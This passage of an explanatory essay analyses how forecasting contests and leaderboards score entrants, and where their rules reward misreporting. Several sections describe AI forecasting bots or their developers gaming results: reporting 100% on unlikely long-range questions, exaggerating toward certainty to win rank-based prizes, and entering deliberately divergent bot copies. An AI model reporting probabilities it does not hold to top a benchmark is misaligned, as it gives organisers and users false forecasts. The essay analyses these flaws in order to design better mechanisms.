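| Filled-in forecast | To handle occasional gaps in a compulsory set | The organiser announces the rule beforehand and uses no newer information than entrants had |
| Sum relative to a baseline | To reward improvements on an existing forecast | The baseline is the score of the price or combined forecast, and skipped questions count as zero |

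For AI forecasters, the compulsory set should usually be the default. A bot can answer another question with little extra effort, whereas people have limited time and may do better work if they specialise. The sum is more suitable when research is expensive and the organiser already has a good forecast, because it is then useful for forecasters to skip questions on which they have nothing to add.

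### Questions that can resolve early

Even a compulsory set can reward false reports if the weight of an answer depends on the outcome. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily scores only up to the day a question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. The forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. If f is this fraction, the best report under the Brier reward is

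r = q/(q + (1 − q)f).

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.10 should report 0.74 for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. If the belief is 0.60 and the event can happen only halfway through the question, the best initial report is 0.75. For a 1% event that can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the formula gives a report of 88%, which is still far above 1%. Sempere and Lawsen's figure of 99.86% for this case comes from an arithmetic slip.

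Counting until the planned close, as Metaculus already did in 2021, fixes this. The first two weeks then have the same weight whether the answer is Yes or No, so f becomes 1 and the best report is q. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the US government tournament through which it became known, but that other participants voted against fixing it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

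Correct weights don't help if forecasters care when they are paid. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that a forecaster who values early payments more will exaggerate the chance of an event that can happen early. Suppose it believes the event has a 60% chance of happening, including a 40% chance of happening early, and it values early payments 10% more than later ones. Its best report under the Brier reward is about 62%. If the question asks whether the event will *not* happen, the forecaster understates the probability instead.

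Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect among 202 people on Metaculus by comparing each person's forecasts on questions with a fixed date and questions that could resolve Yes early. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on questions that could resolve early. The gap remained after adjusting for topic.

Another possible explanation, besides impatience, is that people overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would not happen, and that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse in this way. But someone who expects too much change would make both errors. The study is therefore better evidence that these forecasts are too high than that scoring caused the error.

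A bot's developer may care only about this season's leaderboard. ForecastBench includes a question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. If a leaderboard counts only resolved questions, this one can affect the rankings before 2030 only if it resolves Yes. A developer who doesn't care about later rankings therefore does best by having the bot report 100%, however unlikely the landing is.

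Tests on past questions have a related flaw. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can work out that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question has already been resolved. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

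Live contests can apply the same rule by assigning each question to a season according to its planned close, even if it resolves earlier. Hoga and Lehmann also favour scoring and paying on a fixed date. They consider raising later payments to offset impatience, but the organiser would have to know how impatient each forecaster is. Waiting until a fixed date is simpler, though forecasters may not care about the payment if a question closes in twenty years.

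## Prizes and leaderboards that reward rank

A prize for the best score can give forecasters a reason to misreport, even when they all answer the same questions by the same deadlines. To rank first, a forecaster must outscore its rivals, and the report that maximises its chance of doing so often differs from its belief. A public leaderboard can create the same incentive without prize money, because a developer can advertise that its bot ranked first, which may be worth more than anything the organiser pays.

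### A bonus for coming first

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who value a proper score plus a bonus, B, for beating a rival. Suppose the forecaster from the first section, who puts the probability at 0.60, knows that its only rival has reported 0.70. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.60 raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The lie lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.11², or 0.0121, but raises its expected bonus by 0.2B, so it expects to gain by lying whenever B is above about 0.06. If the organiser pays $100 per unit of Brier reward, a bonus of $7 is enough.

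Forecasters rarely know what a rival has reported. Lichtendahl and Winkler find that even without this knowledge, a forecaster who cares about rank should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. They work out the forecaster's best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium when both care about rank.

A simple case, which is not taken from their paper, gives an idea of the sizes. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and each forecaster's private evidence is equally likely to leave it with any belief between 0 and 1. The two sets of evidence are independent once we know the outcome. Against an honest rival, the best report under the Brier reward plus B is

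r = 0.5 + (q − 0.5)(1 + B)/(1 − B),

as long as this stays between 0 and 1. With B = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 0.60 reports 0.65. If both forecasters want the bonus, each reports about 0.63 in equilibrium. They exaggerate less because exaggerated reports are more spread out, so a small step towards certainty overtakes the rival less often.

An auditor could easily conclude from these reports that the first forecaster is overconfident. Only 60% of the events to which it gives 65% happen, even though its beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler point this out and show that a decision maker who adjusts for the exaggeration can still get calibrated probabilities. But the adjustment depends on how much the forecaster cares about winning, which the organiser usually has to guess.

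Some contestants optimise for rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. A developer could program a forecasting bot to do the same.

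### Whether more questions restore honesty

The basketball tournament has only a few dozen games. Many organisers assume that luck averages out over a longer contest, so that honest forecasters win. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) call this folklore in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, and cite as an example the statistician David Aldous's remark that honesty is best "in the long run". This is a little unfair to Aldous, because his remark in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) is about the average score. Later in that paper, he acknowledges that a contestant who only wants to win should not report truthfully.

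Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities spread from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's reports miss the true probability by a fixed amount, upwards or downwards at random, ranging from zero for the best contestant to 0.30 for the worst. In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually wins. For example, someone who misses by 0.10 beats someone who misses by 0.20 about 92% of the time. But when all 300 compete, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never win.

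The best forecasters all submit nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters submit more varied probabilities, and a few are lucky enough to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. Aldous gives the example of 100 questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving yes. A perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who picks 0.40 or 0.60 at random on each question averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they beat the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a contest with hundreds of such forecasters, many will beat the perfect one.

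The result depends on the best contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous made everybody's errors 0.15 larger, accurate contestants became the most likely winners, though less reliably than one might expect. The contestants' errors are also independent in the simulation. AI forecasters that read the same news probably make similar errors, which would leave fewer lucky outliers but make it easier for a developer to stand out on purpose.

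A forecaster in a strong field can gain from the same variance by misreporting deliberately, which nobody in the simulation does. Suppose it believes the probability is 0.60 on each of 100 independent questions, and expects to need a total squared error of 22 or less to win. (Treating the target as fixed is a simplification, since rivals' scores depend on the same outcomes.) If it reports honestly, its error averages 24, and it reaches the target about 2.5% of the time. If it reports 0.70 throughout, its error averages 25 but varies twice as much, and it reaches the target about 6% of the time. Reporting 0.80 brings the chance back down to 2.5%.

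### A leader with something to protect

A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Monroe and colleagues study a contest in which the highest total Brier score wins. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while its rivals know nothing and believe 0.50. Suppose one outcome of each event has a 60% chance, and only the leader knows which. If we label that outcome "yes", the leader believes 0.60 each time.

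The proof is geometric. A forecaster's reports on all the questions form a point in space, with one coordinate per question, and the outcomes form another point. Since the Brier score adds up squared distances, the winner is whoever's point is closest to the outcomes. If the rivals report 0.50 on everything and the leader reports r, the leader wins when the share of events that happen is greater than

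(r + 0.5)/2.

A leader that reports honestly therefore needs more than 55% of the events to happen in order to win. If the leader reports 0.55 instead, the threshold falls to 52.5%, so it wins whenever an honest report would have won and in some other cases. The table gives the leader's chance of winning outright.

| Leader's report (r) | Share of events needed | 20 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
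|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Over 60% | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.60 (honest) | Over 55% | 60% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 0.55 | Over 52.5% | 76% | 94% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.51 | Over 50.5% | 76% | 97% | Over 99.99% |

Monroe and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the rivals' reports may differ somewhat from 0.50. If there are enough questions and the leader is sufficiently better informed than its rivals, it does better by reporting halfway between its own belief and theirs than with any nearly honest report. No nearly honest equilibrium exists under those conditions, and adding more questions doesn't create one.

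So the folklore is false as a statement about the best report. The table suggests that it is closer to the truth about what lying is worth. With 100 questions, moderating from 0.60 to 0.55 adds 12 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, but with 1,000 it adds less than a tenth of a point. The paper's own example has the same feature. Monroe and colleagues say that with a belief of 0.90 and at least 32 questions, moderating by 0.20 on every question beats any report that stays within about 0.04 of the belief. But an honest leader in that position already wins more than 99.9% of the time against rivals at 0.50. (The example also doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions as printed, which for this belief would require about 2,300 questions.)

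This is only partly reassuring, because careless reports, like honest ones, barely reduce the leader's chance of winning. With 1,000 questions, it can report anything from 0.51 to 0.60 and be practically certain to win. The prize then identifies the best forecaster but gives it very little reason to supply accurate probabilities. That may not matter to an organiser who only wants to hire the winner, but it should matter to one who wants to use the forecasts.

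With very few questions, even the best-informed forecaster exaggerates. In the equilibrium for a single question and one rival, the better-informed forecaster reports certainty and the rival picks 0 or 1 at random. If the better-informed forecaster's belief is 0.60, it wins 55% of the time. With two questions, it reports 0.50 on both 37.5% of the time and otherwise reports certainty on one and 0.50 on the other, so it never reports its belief of 0.60. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for longer contests.

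### When two rivals are nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also find that two competing forecasters report close to their beliefs if each thinks it has a reasonable chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%, and is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and the outcomes. Under these conditions, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with a forecaster's proper score on any one question, so maximising that chance is almost the same as maximising the score. For a forecaster far ahead or far behind, the relationship is curved, so the variance of the score also matters.

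The guarantee is hard to satisfy because it requires the difference between the two total scores to have a standard deviation above 4. If the forecasters typically disagree by ten percentage points on questions near 50%, the score difference on each question has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and it takes about 1,600 questions for the total to reach 4. For both to have a realistic chance of winning over that many questions, their average squared errors must be within about 0.002 of each other. That is less than the 0.003 gap between GPT-5 and the market price in Prophet Arena's data. The theorem doesn't establish that smaller contests are nearly honest, though they may be in practice.

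It also covers only two forecasters. In a larger group of equally good ones, each has to beat the others' best score, which is likely to be well above its own average. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect good forecasters to exaggerate in most real contests, and expect moderation only in the rarer case where one forecaster is far ahead. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that they can't tell whether they are ahead or behind. This is easy to do and probably helps, though a developer with results from previous seasons will still have a fair idea of where they stand.

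### Questions that depend on the same event

These calculations all treat the questions as independent, but Paleka and colleagues describe a case where they aren't. In September 2024, an AI system has to forecast political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest system works out a probability for each question under each winner and averages the two. A system that wants to top the benchmark should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. If it picked correctly, it beats the honest system on many questions at once.

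They simplify the problem to two coins. A hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether a second coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the forecasters then predict many flips of the second coin. An honest forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each flip. One rival always says 2/3 and another always 1/3. The table shows their expected log scores per flip.

| Report on every flip | If the coin favours heads | If it favours tails | Average |
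|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the highest average score across both outcomes of the hidden coin, but in each outcome one of the two gamblers has a higher expected score. With 100 flips, the honest forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time. Adding flips lowers that chance further, because it leaves less room for a lucky win. A prize contest with 100 questions that all depend on one election therefore works more like a contest with a single question.

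Paleka and colleagues quote the human winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning and took into account how many competitors were making similar predictions. They consider it unclear whether AI forecasters do anything similar, since models often give inconsistent answers to related questions. But ranking can reward biased forecasts even if no model is strategic. If developers test many systems with different political leanings, the one whose leaning matches the election result will rank first, and people will select it for further use.

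The best remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election affects more than one of them. Paleka and colleagues stress that the date when forecasts are made must change too. If a system forecasts events in 2025 and 2026 from the same day in September 2024, a correct guess about the election helps it in both years.

### Metaculus's squared scores

Metaculus pays forecasters in proportion to the square of their summed Peer scores, rather than paying only the winner. Anyone whose sum is negative gets nothing. In its FAQ, Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" if the tournament has enough independent questions.

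Take a forecaster who believes 0.60 on one question where all its rivals report 0.50, and suppose it has earned T points on other questions. If it reports r, its Peer score is 100 ln(2r) if the event happens and 100 ln(2(1 − r)) if it doesn't. Treat the other forecasters' totals as fixed. The expected prize is then proportional to

q(T + 100 ln(2r))² + (1 − q)(T + 100 ln(2(1 − r)))²,

where a negative total counts as zero. Setting the slope to zero gives

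r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × (total if it happens)/(total if it doesn't).

This has the same form as the hedging formula for forecasters with their own positions, but it has the opposite effect. Squaring makes an extra point worth more to a forecaster that already has a high total, so the forecaster gambles instead of hedging.

| Points from other questions (T) | Best report for a belief of 0.60 | Gain in expected prize over honesty |
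|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.602 | Under 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.004% |
| 300 | 0.65 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.999, the highest Metaculus allows | 59% |

The best report jumps to the limit when the forecaster has earned less than about 220 points on the other questions. With 100 points, the forecaster accepts a 40% chance of losing its whole prize for a 60% chance of a much bigger one. If the other questions haven't resolved yet, the formula still works with the expected total in place of T, provided the total is very unlikely to fall below zero.

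Metaculus's claim is therefore fair for the leaders of a large tournament, but much less accurate for the rest of the field. GreeneiBot2 won the Spring 2026 bot tournament with about 5,400 points, and a developer with that score has no reason to make distortions this small. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so the average total is also zero, and many entrants must be near or below the range where gambling helps.

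These entrants are competing for very little money, because a forecaster with 100 points gets 1/2,500 of the prize of one with 5,000. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives them another reason to gamble. If a winner with 5,400 points received $10,000, a forecaster would need about 380 points to be paid anything. A bot that expects to finish with 100 points would therefore lose no prize money by exaggerating on many questions. This exaggeration does harm mainly if Metaculus or its clients use these bots' forecasts, for example in an average over all entrants.

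Metaculus's claim depends heavily on the word "independent". Leaving aside the floor at zero, the expected square of a total equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the rule rewards variance directly. Suppose a tournament includes 100 flips of the coin in the last example, and everyone else reports 1/2. A forecaster that always reports 2/3 gains about 570 points on average if the hidden coin favours heads and loses about 1,740 if it favours tails. This gamble lowers the expected prize by about 16% for a forecaster with 5,000 points from other questions, but raises it by about 28% for one with 1,000 points. Metaculus reduces the size of such gambles by giving less weight to questions it judges to be highly correlated, but it can do this only for links it notices beforehand.

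Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that Metaculus squares Peer scores to divide prize money because it wanted a simple rule that rewards top forecasters without giving them everything, moderately penalises people who join late, and doesn't change much when someone adds an easy question. Encouraging honest forecasts isn't among the listed reasons. Paying in proportion to the plain sum of scores spread the money too thinly. When Metaculus recalculated the prizes of past tournaments using squared scores, the best forecaster got 21% on average, compared with 41% under the old system, and the top ten got 73%. With squaring, a forecaster who joins halfway through gets about a quarter of the prize they would otherwise have earned. Metaculus also considered exponentials of the scores, but these either spread the money too evenly or punished latecomers too heavily.

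These aims are sensible, but pursuing them slightly weakens the incentive to report honestly. The plain sum would have kept honest reports optimal for anyone sure of finishing above zero, because it is a linear function of a proper score. Squaring it distorts that incentive slightly for the leaders and severely for everyone near zero. A single prize for first place would distort it more for nearly everybody. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks one winner by a fixed rule, without a lottery, can make honesty strictly best in every situation.

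### Picking the best of many models

The top score on a leaderboard usually overstates the entrant's skill, even if every entrant is honest. Each score combines skill and luck, and whoever ranks first has probably had both. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten models are equally accurate and each one's average squared error contains independent luck with a standard deviation of 0.003. The top-ranked model will look about 0.005 better than it is, on average, which would be a respectable lead on a forecasting leaderboard.

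Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck inflates the top score on 14 AI benchmarks, none of them about forecasting. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After scaling this gap for sample size, they estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Of 173 models, 13 formed a leading group that the data couldn't reliably separate.

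They tested the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. An organiser of a forecasting contest could use the same method, but should resample whole groups of related questions, since the theory assumes independent tasks. The method also can't detect a lucky guess about an election, because every resample reflects the same election result and the system that guessed it correctly will keep winning.

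Developers can exploit the winner's curse by entering several versions of a model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study websites that rank chatbots by asking users to choose between pairs of answers. Each copy of a model gets its own random set of votes, which gives the developer another chance to come first. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect, and prove that a developer gains from entering copies if its model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. In an earlier experiment they describe, researchers entered two identical copies of a model on the ranking site Arena, and one finished several places above the other.

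Identical forecasting bots would get identical scores, so a developer has to make the copies different. In the coin example, it could enter one bot that always says 2/3 and another that always says 1/3. With 100 flips, one of them would beat the honest forecaster about 96% of the time. The developer could then advertise only the winner. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed two entries per participant, enough to use this strategy.

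Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes put them in a different order, the organiser gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. The copy that the developer ranked first keeps its own score, and no other copy can finish above it, so extra copies add almost nothing to the chance of winning. The same rule should work for forecasting bots. A developer with one bot for each election result would have to say beforehand which bot it ranks first. That would leave it with one gamble instead of two, but it would still have a reason to make that one.

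Developers can also tune a single model for the test. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a benchmark as a game in which developers see the rules, then decide how much effort to spend on raising their scores on that benchmark. They prove that under the usual rules the game between developers has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing how much they tune. This may help explain why developers keep chasing small improvements.

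Their proposed solution is tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same additional training for the benchmark before scoring it. This reduces the advantage a developer gains from its own preparation. Under mild conditions, the game then has a single equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. For forecasting, this could remove the advantage of a model that has merely practised a benchmark's question templates. ForecastBench, for instance, draws many of its questions from a few fixed templates about prices, temperatures and conflicts.

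Tune-before-test would be harder to apply to the bots that enter forecasting tournaments, because a bot's performance also depends on its prompts, its searches and how it combines several answers. The organiser would need to train the underlying model without disturbing the rest. The developer would still control the last step before submission, and could push an honest probability towards 0 or 1 if only first place counted.

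## Sharing a prize pool without rewarding exaggeration

An organiser can reward forecasters for beating one another and still keep them honest, as long as each payment, unlike a first-place prize, rises linearly with the forecaster's own proper score.

In 2004, Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed the simplest payment that keeps honest reporting optimal. As Witkowski and colleagues describe it, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero, so the less accurate forecasters pay the more accurate ones and the organiser pays nothing. Metaculus's Peer score applies the same formula to the log score and multiplies the result by 100, so honesty is optimal there too.

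### Pools with stakes

In a wagering mechanism, forecasters also stake money on their reports. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues introduced the weighted-score version in 2008, and Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, set out its formula. The organiser uses a proper score that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 − (r − y)². A forecaster that stakes w receives, on top of its returned stake,

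w × (own score − average score of all forecasters, weighted by stake).

Suppose three forecasters stake 1 each and report 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The last column shows each forecaster's expected payout, calculated from its own belief.

| Report | Score if yes | Payout if yes | Payout if no | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.19 | −0.28 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
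| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.26 | +0.27 | +0.11 |

If the event happens, the average score is 0.77, and each forecaster's payout is their score minus that average. Differences from an average always sum to zero, so the pool balances whatever the outcome. Nobody can lose more than their stake, because scores never differ by more than 1.

The average includes the forecaster's own score, which weakens the reward for accuracy. If a forecaster stakes w and all stakes total W, its own score is multiplied by w(1 − w/W) in its payout. With three equal stakes of 1, the multiplier is two-thirds. Because the multiplier doesn't depend on the report, honesty is still the best choice.

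All three forecasters expect to profit from a pool that pays out exactly what it takes in. Their expectations can't all be right, and they would have reason to reconsider if they saw one another's reports. Lambert's analysis assumes "immutable beliefs", meaning that forecasters don't reconsider because they treat other people's reports as opinions that contain no information about the event. Forecasters who do learn from others may decline to take part, since a rival who is eager to bet may know something they don't.

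A forecaster's best report can also differ from its belief if rivals' stakes depend on what they know. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.60 and stakes 1 against a single rival with inside information, who will stake 3 if the event is going to happen and 1 if it isn't. The forecaster's score is then multiplied by 3/4 if the event happens and by 1/2 if it doesn't, so its best report is about 0.69. If the rivals' stakes totalled 30 or 10 instead, the best report would be about 0.61. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to the number of forecasters. An organiser can remove it by fixing the stakes in advance.

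Other schemes that rely on immutable beliefs can fail even with equal stakes. Witkowski and colleagues analyse another design from the 2008 paper, in which two forecasters' reports set the size of the payments to two others. An expert who believes the probability is 0.80 should report about 0.84, because the other forecasters tend to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen, which makes the expert's score count for more.

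Stakes protect the pool against developers who enter several copies of a bot. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, the forecaster at 0.8 earns 0.285 with one entry and 0.38 with two. In the weighted-score pool, splitting a stake of 1 between two copies leaves that forecaster's total payout at 0.19. The protection is lost if the organiser gives every entry its own free stake.

Stakes are a poor guide to confidence, however, because a forecaster should stake as much as the rules allow if it expects to beat the others' average score, and nothing otherwise. Forecasters also risk much less than they stake. In the example, the worst forecaster gave only a 30% chance to something that happened, but it loses only about a quarter of its stake.

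### Profiting from other people's disagreement

A forecaster in the weighted-score pool can sometimes make money without knowing anything about the event. Suppose all stakes are 1 and two rivals report 0.2 and 0.8. A third forecaster that reports 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever happens, while the rivals' scores average 0.66. It makes a profit of 0.06 either way. Economists call such a riskless profit arbitrage.

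A forecaster gets the same advantage by copying the crowd on a platform that compares each forecaster's score with the average of its rivals' scores. Here, any report between about 0.42 and 0.58 earns a profit whatever the outcome.

Honest reporting still earns more on average than arbitrage. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.60 expects 0.067 from reporting it and a certain 0.06 from reporting 0.5. The difference is small enough that a risk-averse forecaster might choose the certain 0.06. The pool also pays forecasters for noticing that others disagree, though the organiser could have averaged the conflicting reports itself. Sealing the reports makes arbitrage harder, but a developer who has seen rival bots' past forecasts may be able to guess what they will report.

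Yiling Chen, Nikhil Devanur and colleagues proposed a fix in 2014. The organiser compares a forecaster's score with the score of the others' average forecast, rather than the average of their scores. In the example, the rivals' average forecast is 0.5, so a third forecaster who reports 0.5 earns zero. A forecaster's own report still doesn't affect the score it is compared with, so honesty remains optimal.

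The repaired pool usually takes in more than it pays out. With the same two-thirds factor as before, the forecasters at 0.2 and 0.8 receive −0.345 and +0.255 if the event happens, and the organiser keeps the remaining 0.09. The repair also has the odd effect that a forecaster can now gain when a rival becomes more accurate. In what is essentially an example from Luo and colleagues, a forecaster believes the probability is 0.50, one rival reports 1 with a stake of 1, and another reports 0 with a stake of 2. The rivals' weighted average is 1/3. If the first rival switches to 0.50, the average falls to 1/6, which is further from the forecaster's belief, so the forecaster expects a larger profit.

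Chen and colleagues remove riskless profit differently, by holding a lottery. Each forecaster gets tickets in proportion to its stake plus its weighted-score payout, and one winner takes the whole pool. In the table's example, the forecasters would have chances of 40%, 36% and 25% of winning the pool of 3. Expected payouts don't change, so honesty stays optimal for anyone who values money linearly, but each forecaster can now lose its whole stake. The forecaster who reports the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.8 still makes 0.06 on average, though that profit is now risky.

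### Forecasters who work together

Neither repair stops a group from coordinating. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues give an example in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*. Three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each is paid a Brier score in dollars. If they report honestly, they earn a total of $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If they all report their average, 0.4, those totals rise to $1.92 and $2.52, so the group has an extra eight cents to share whether or not it rains.

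To do this, people need to find partners they trust, but a developer with three bots doesn't. An intermediary could also collect forecasts from several sources, submit the average on behalf of each and keep the difference in payouts. The organiser then sees identical forecasts from sources that disagreed, which may make it overconfident in the combined forecast, and it can't tell which source was the most accurate.

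The 2014 repair makes this form of collusion more profitable. Suppose two partners in a pool of three believe the probability is 0.40 and 0.80 respectively, and both report 0.60. In the weighted-score pool they gain about 0.027 between them, which comes from the third forecaster. In the repaired pool they gain 0.04 between them, which comes from the surplus the organiser would have kept.

Samuel Chun and Ross Shachter showed in 2011 that groups can exploit every strictly proper scoring rule, Hanson's market makers, and Kilgour and Gerchak's rule in this way. They doubted that any strictly proper payment could prevent this. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, provided every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Under their rule, a group's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports, and any change in that sum lowers the payment under one of the two outcomes.

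With five forecasters and reports limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, the payments could run into trillions of dollars. The organiser can divide them all by a large number, but forecasters whose reports average about 0.5 would then receive almost nothing, whatever they reported. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a strictly proper payment can resist collusion for all reports.

They consider a weaker scheme more practical. Every forecaster receives the score of the median report. A group can change the median only by lowering its own payment under one of the outcomes. Lying never helps a forecaster, and it hurts one who turns out to be the median. To distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, the organiser adds a larger payment, such as $1 for being on the right side of 50%. The payment based on the median has to be small. If the median score counts in full, three forecasters with beliefs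 of 1, 1 and 0 can all report 0.5 and raise their total from $1 to $2.25 if the event doesn't happen, and from $5 to $5.25 if it does.

This scheme gives a forecaster that doesn't expect to be near the median almost no reason to distinguish 0.70 from 0.90. For most AI contests, limiting each owner to one entry and checking owners' identities will probably do more good.

### Awarding a single prize by lottery

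Organisers often have one prize to give, such as a contract or a title, and can't divide it. Witkowski and colleagues, who proved that no fixed rule for picking a winner makes honesty strictly best, use a lottery instead. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

This lottery converts Kilgour and Gerchak's payment into each forecaster's chance of winning. If the event happens, the three forecasters who reported 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 have chances of 43%, 37% and 20%. The chances always add up to 100% and are never negative.

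A simpler method, dividing each score by the total of all scores, rewards lying. In Witkowski and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes 0.50 and its only rival reports 1. An honest report gives the forecaster a 71% chance of winning, and a report of 0.80 gives it 74%. The total is smaller when the rival is wrong than when it is right, so the forecaster's score counts for different amounts under the two outcomes. Subtracting the others' average avoids this problem.

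For several events, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances of winning across the events and draws one winner. Honest reporting is then strictly best whatever rivals report and however the events are related, and this doesn't require immutable beliefs. As with the lottery tickets described earlier, dislike of risk doesn't matter unless the forecaster has an outside position to hedge. A more accurate forecaster always has a better chance of winning than a less accurate one. With two forecasters and one event, no other smooth rule that makes honesty best, treats forecasters alike and favours the more accurate one can favour that forecaster more strongly.

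This method still favours the better forecaster only slightly. If one forecaster correctly reports a probability of 0.60 and its rival reports 0.50, the first has an expected score 0.01 higher and wins 50.5% of the time. Averaging scores over more events of the same kind leaves that chance unchanged. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 would win at most 2% of the time.

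To make better use of many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains strictly best if forecasters also believe the events are independent, meaning that learning one event's outcome, or rivals' reports on it, would not change their beliefs about another. The organiser must collect all reports before drawing any lottery, so that nobody knows who is ahead when they report.

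If the independence condition fails, a forecaster can improve its chances by exaggerating. In the previous section's example, a hidden coin makes a second coin land heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.50 for each of 1,000 flips, and its only rival always reports 2/3. If the hidden coin favours tails, the forecaster will almost certainly win anyway, so extra lottery wins matter mainly if the hidden coin favours heads. An honest forecaster wins the prize about 59% of the time, while one that reports about 0.585 on every flip wins about 68%.

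### How many events it takes

The next table shows how often each selection method picks a forecaster who correctly believes 0.60 over a rival who believes 0.50, when both report honestly and the events are independent. The last column shows a compromise explained below.

| Events | Highest total score | One lottery on average scores | Most lotteries won | Weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 50.5% | 54% | 52% |
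| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.5% | 62% | 73% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50.5% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

When one forecaster knows only slightly more than another, separate lotteries need about 27,000 events to give the better one a 95% chance of winning the most. They need far fewer when the gap in knowledge is large. If one forecaster correctly gives each event a probability of 0.90 and a rival says 0.50, the first wins each lottery 58% of the time, so 100 events are enough for about a 95% chance.

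Large fields make the problem worse because the lottery wins are spread among more entrants. If Metaculus had run a separate lottery for each of the 297 questions in its Spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots, the prize would have gone almost at random. A typical bot would have expected to win 1.72 lotteries, and a bot whose squared error was 0.05 lower than the others' average, a very large lead, would have expected to win 1.80.

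In 2021, Rafael Frongillo and colleagues worked out how many events a contest needs to pick a nearly optimal forecaster from n candidates. The lottery method needs on the order of n log n events. Standard online-learning algorithms, which adjust the weight on each forecaster as results come in, need only on the order of log n, which is the best possible rate even when every forecaster is honest. But with these algorithms, the organiser has to accept reports that are only approximately honest.

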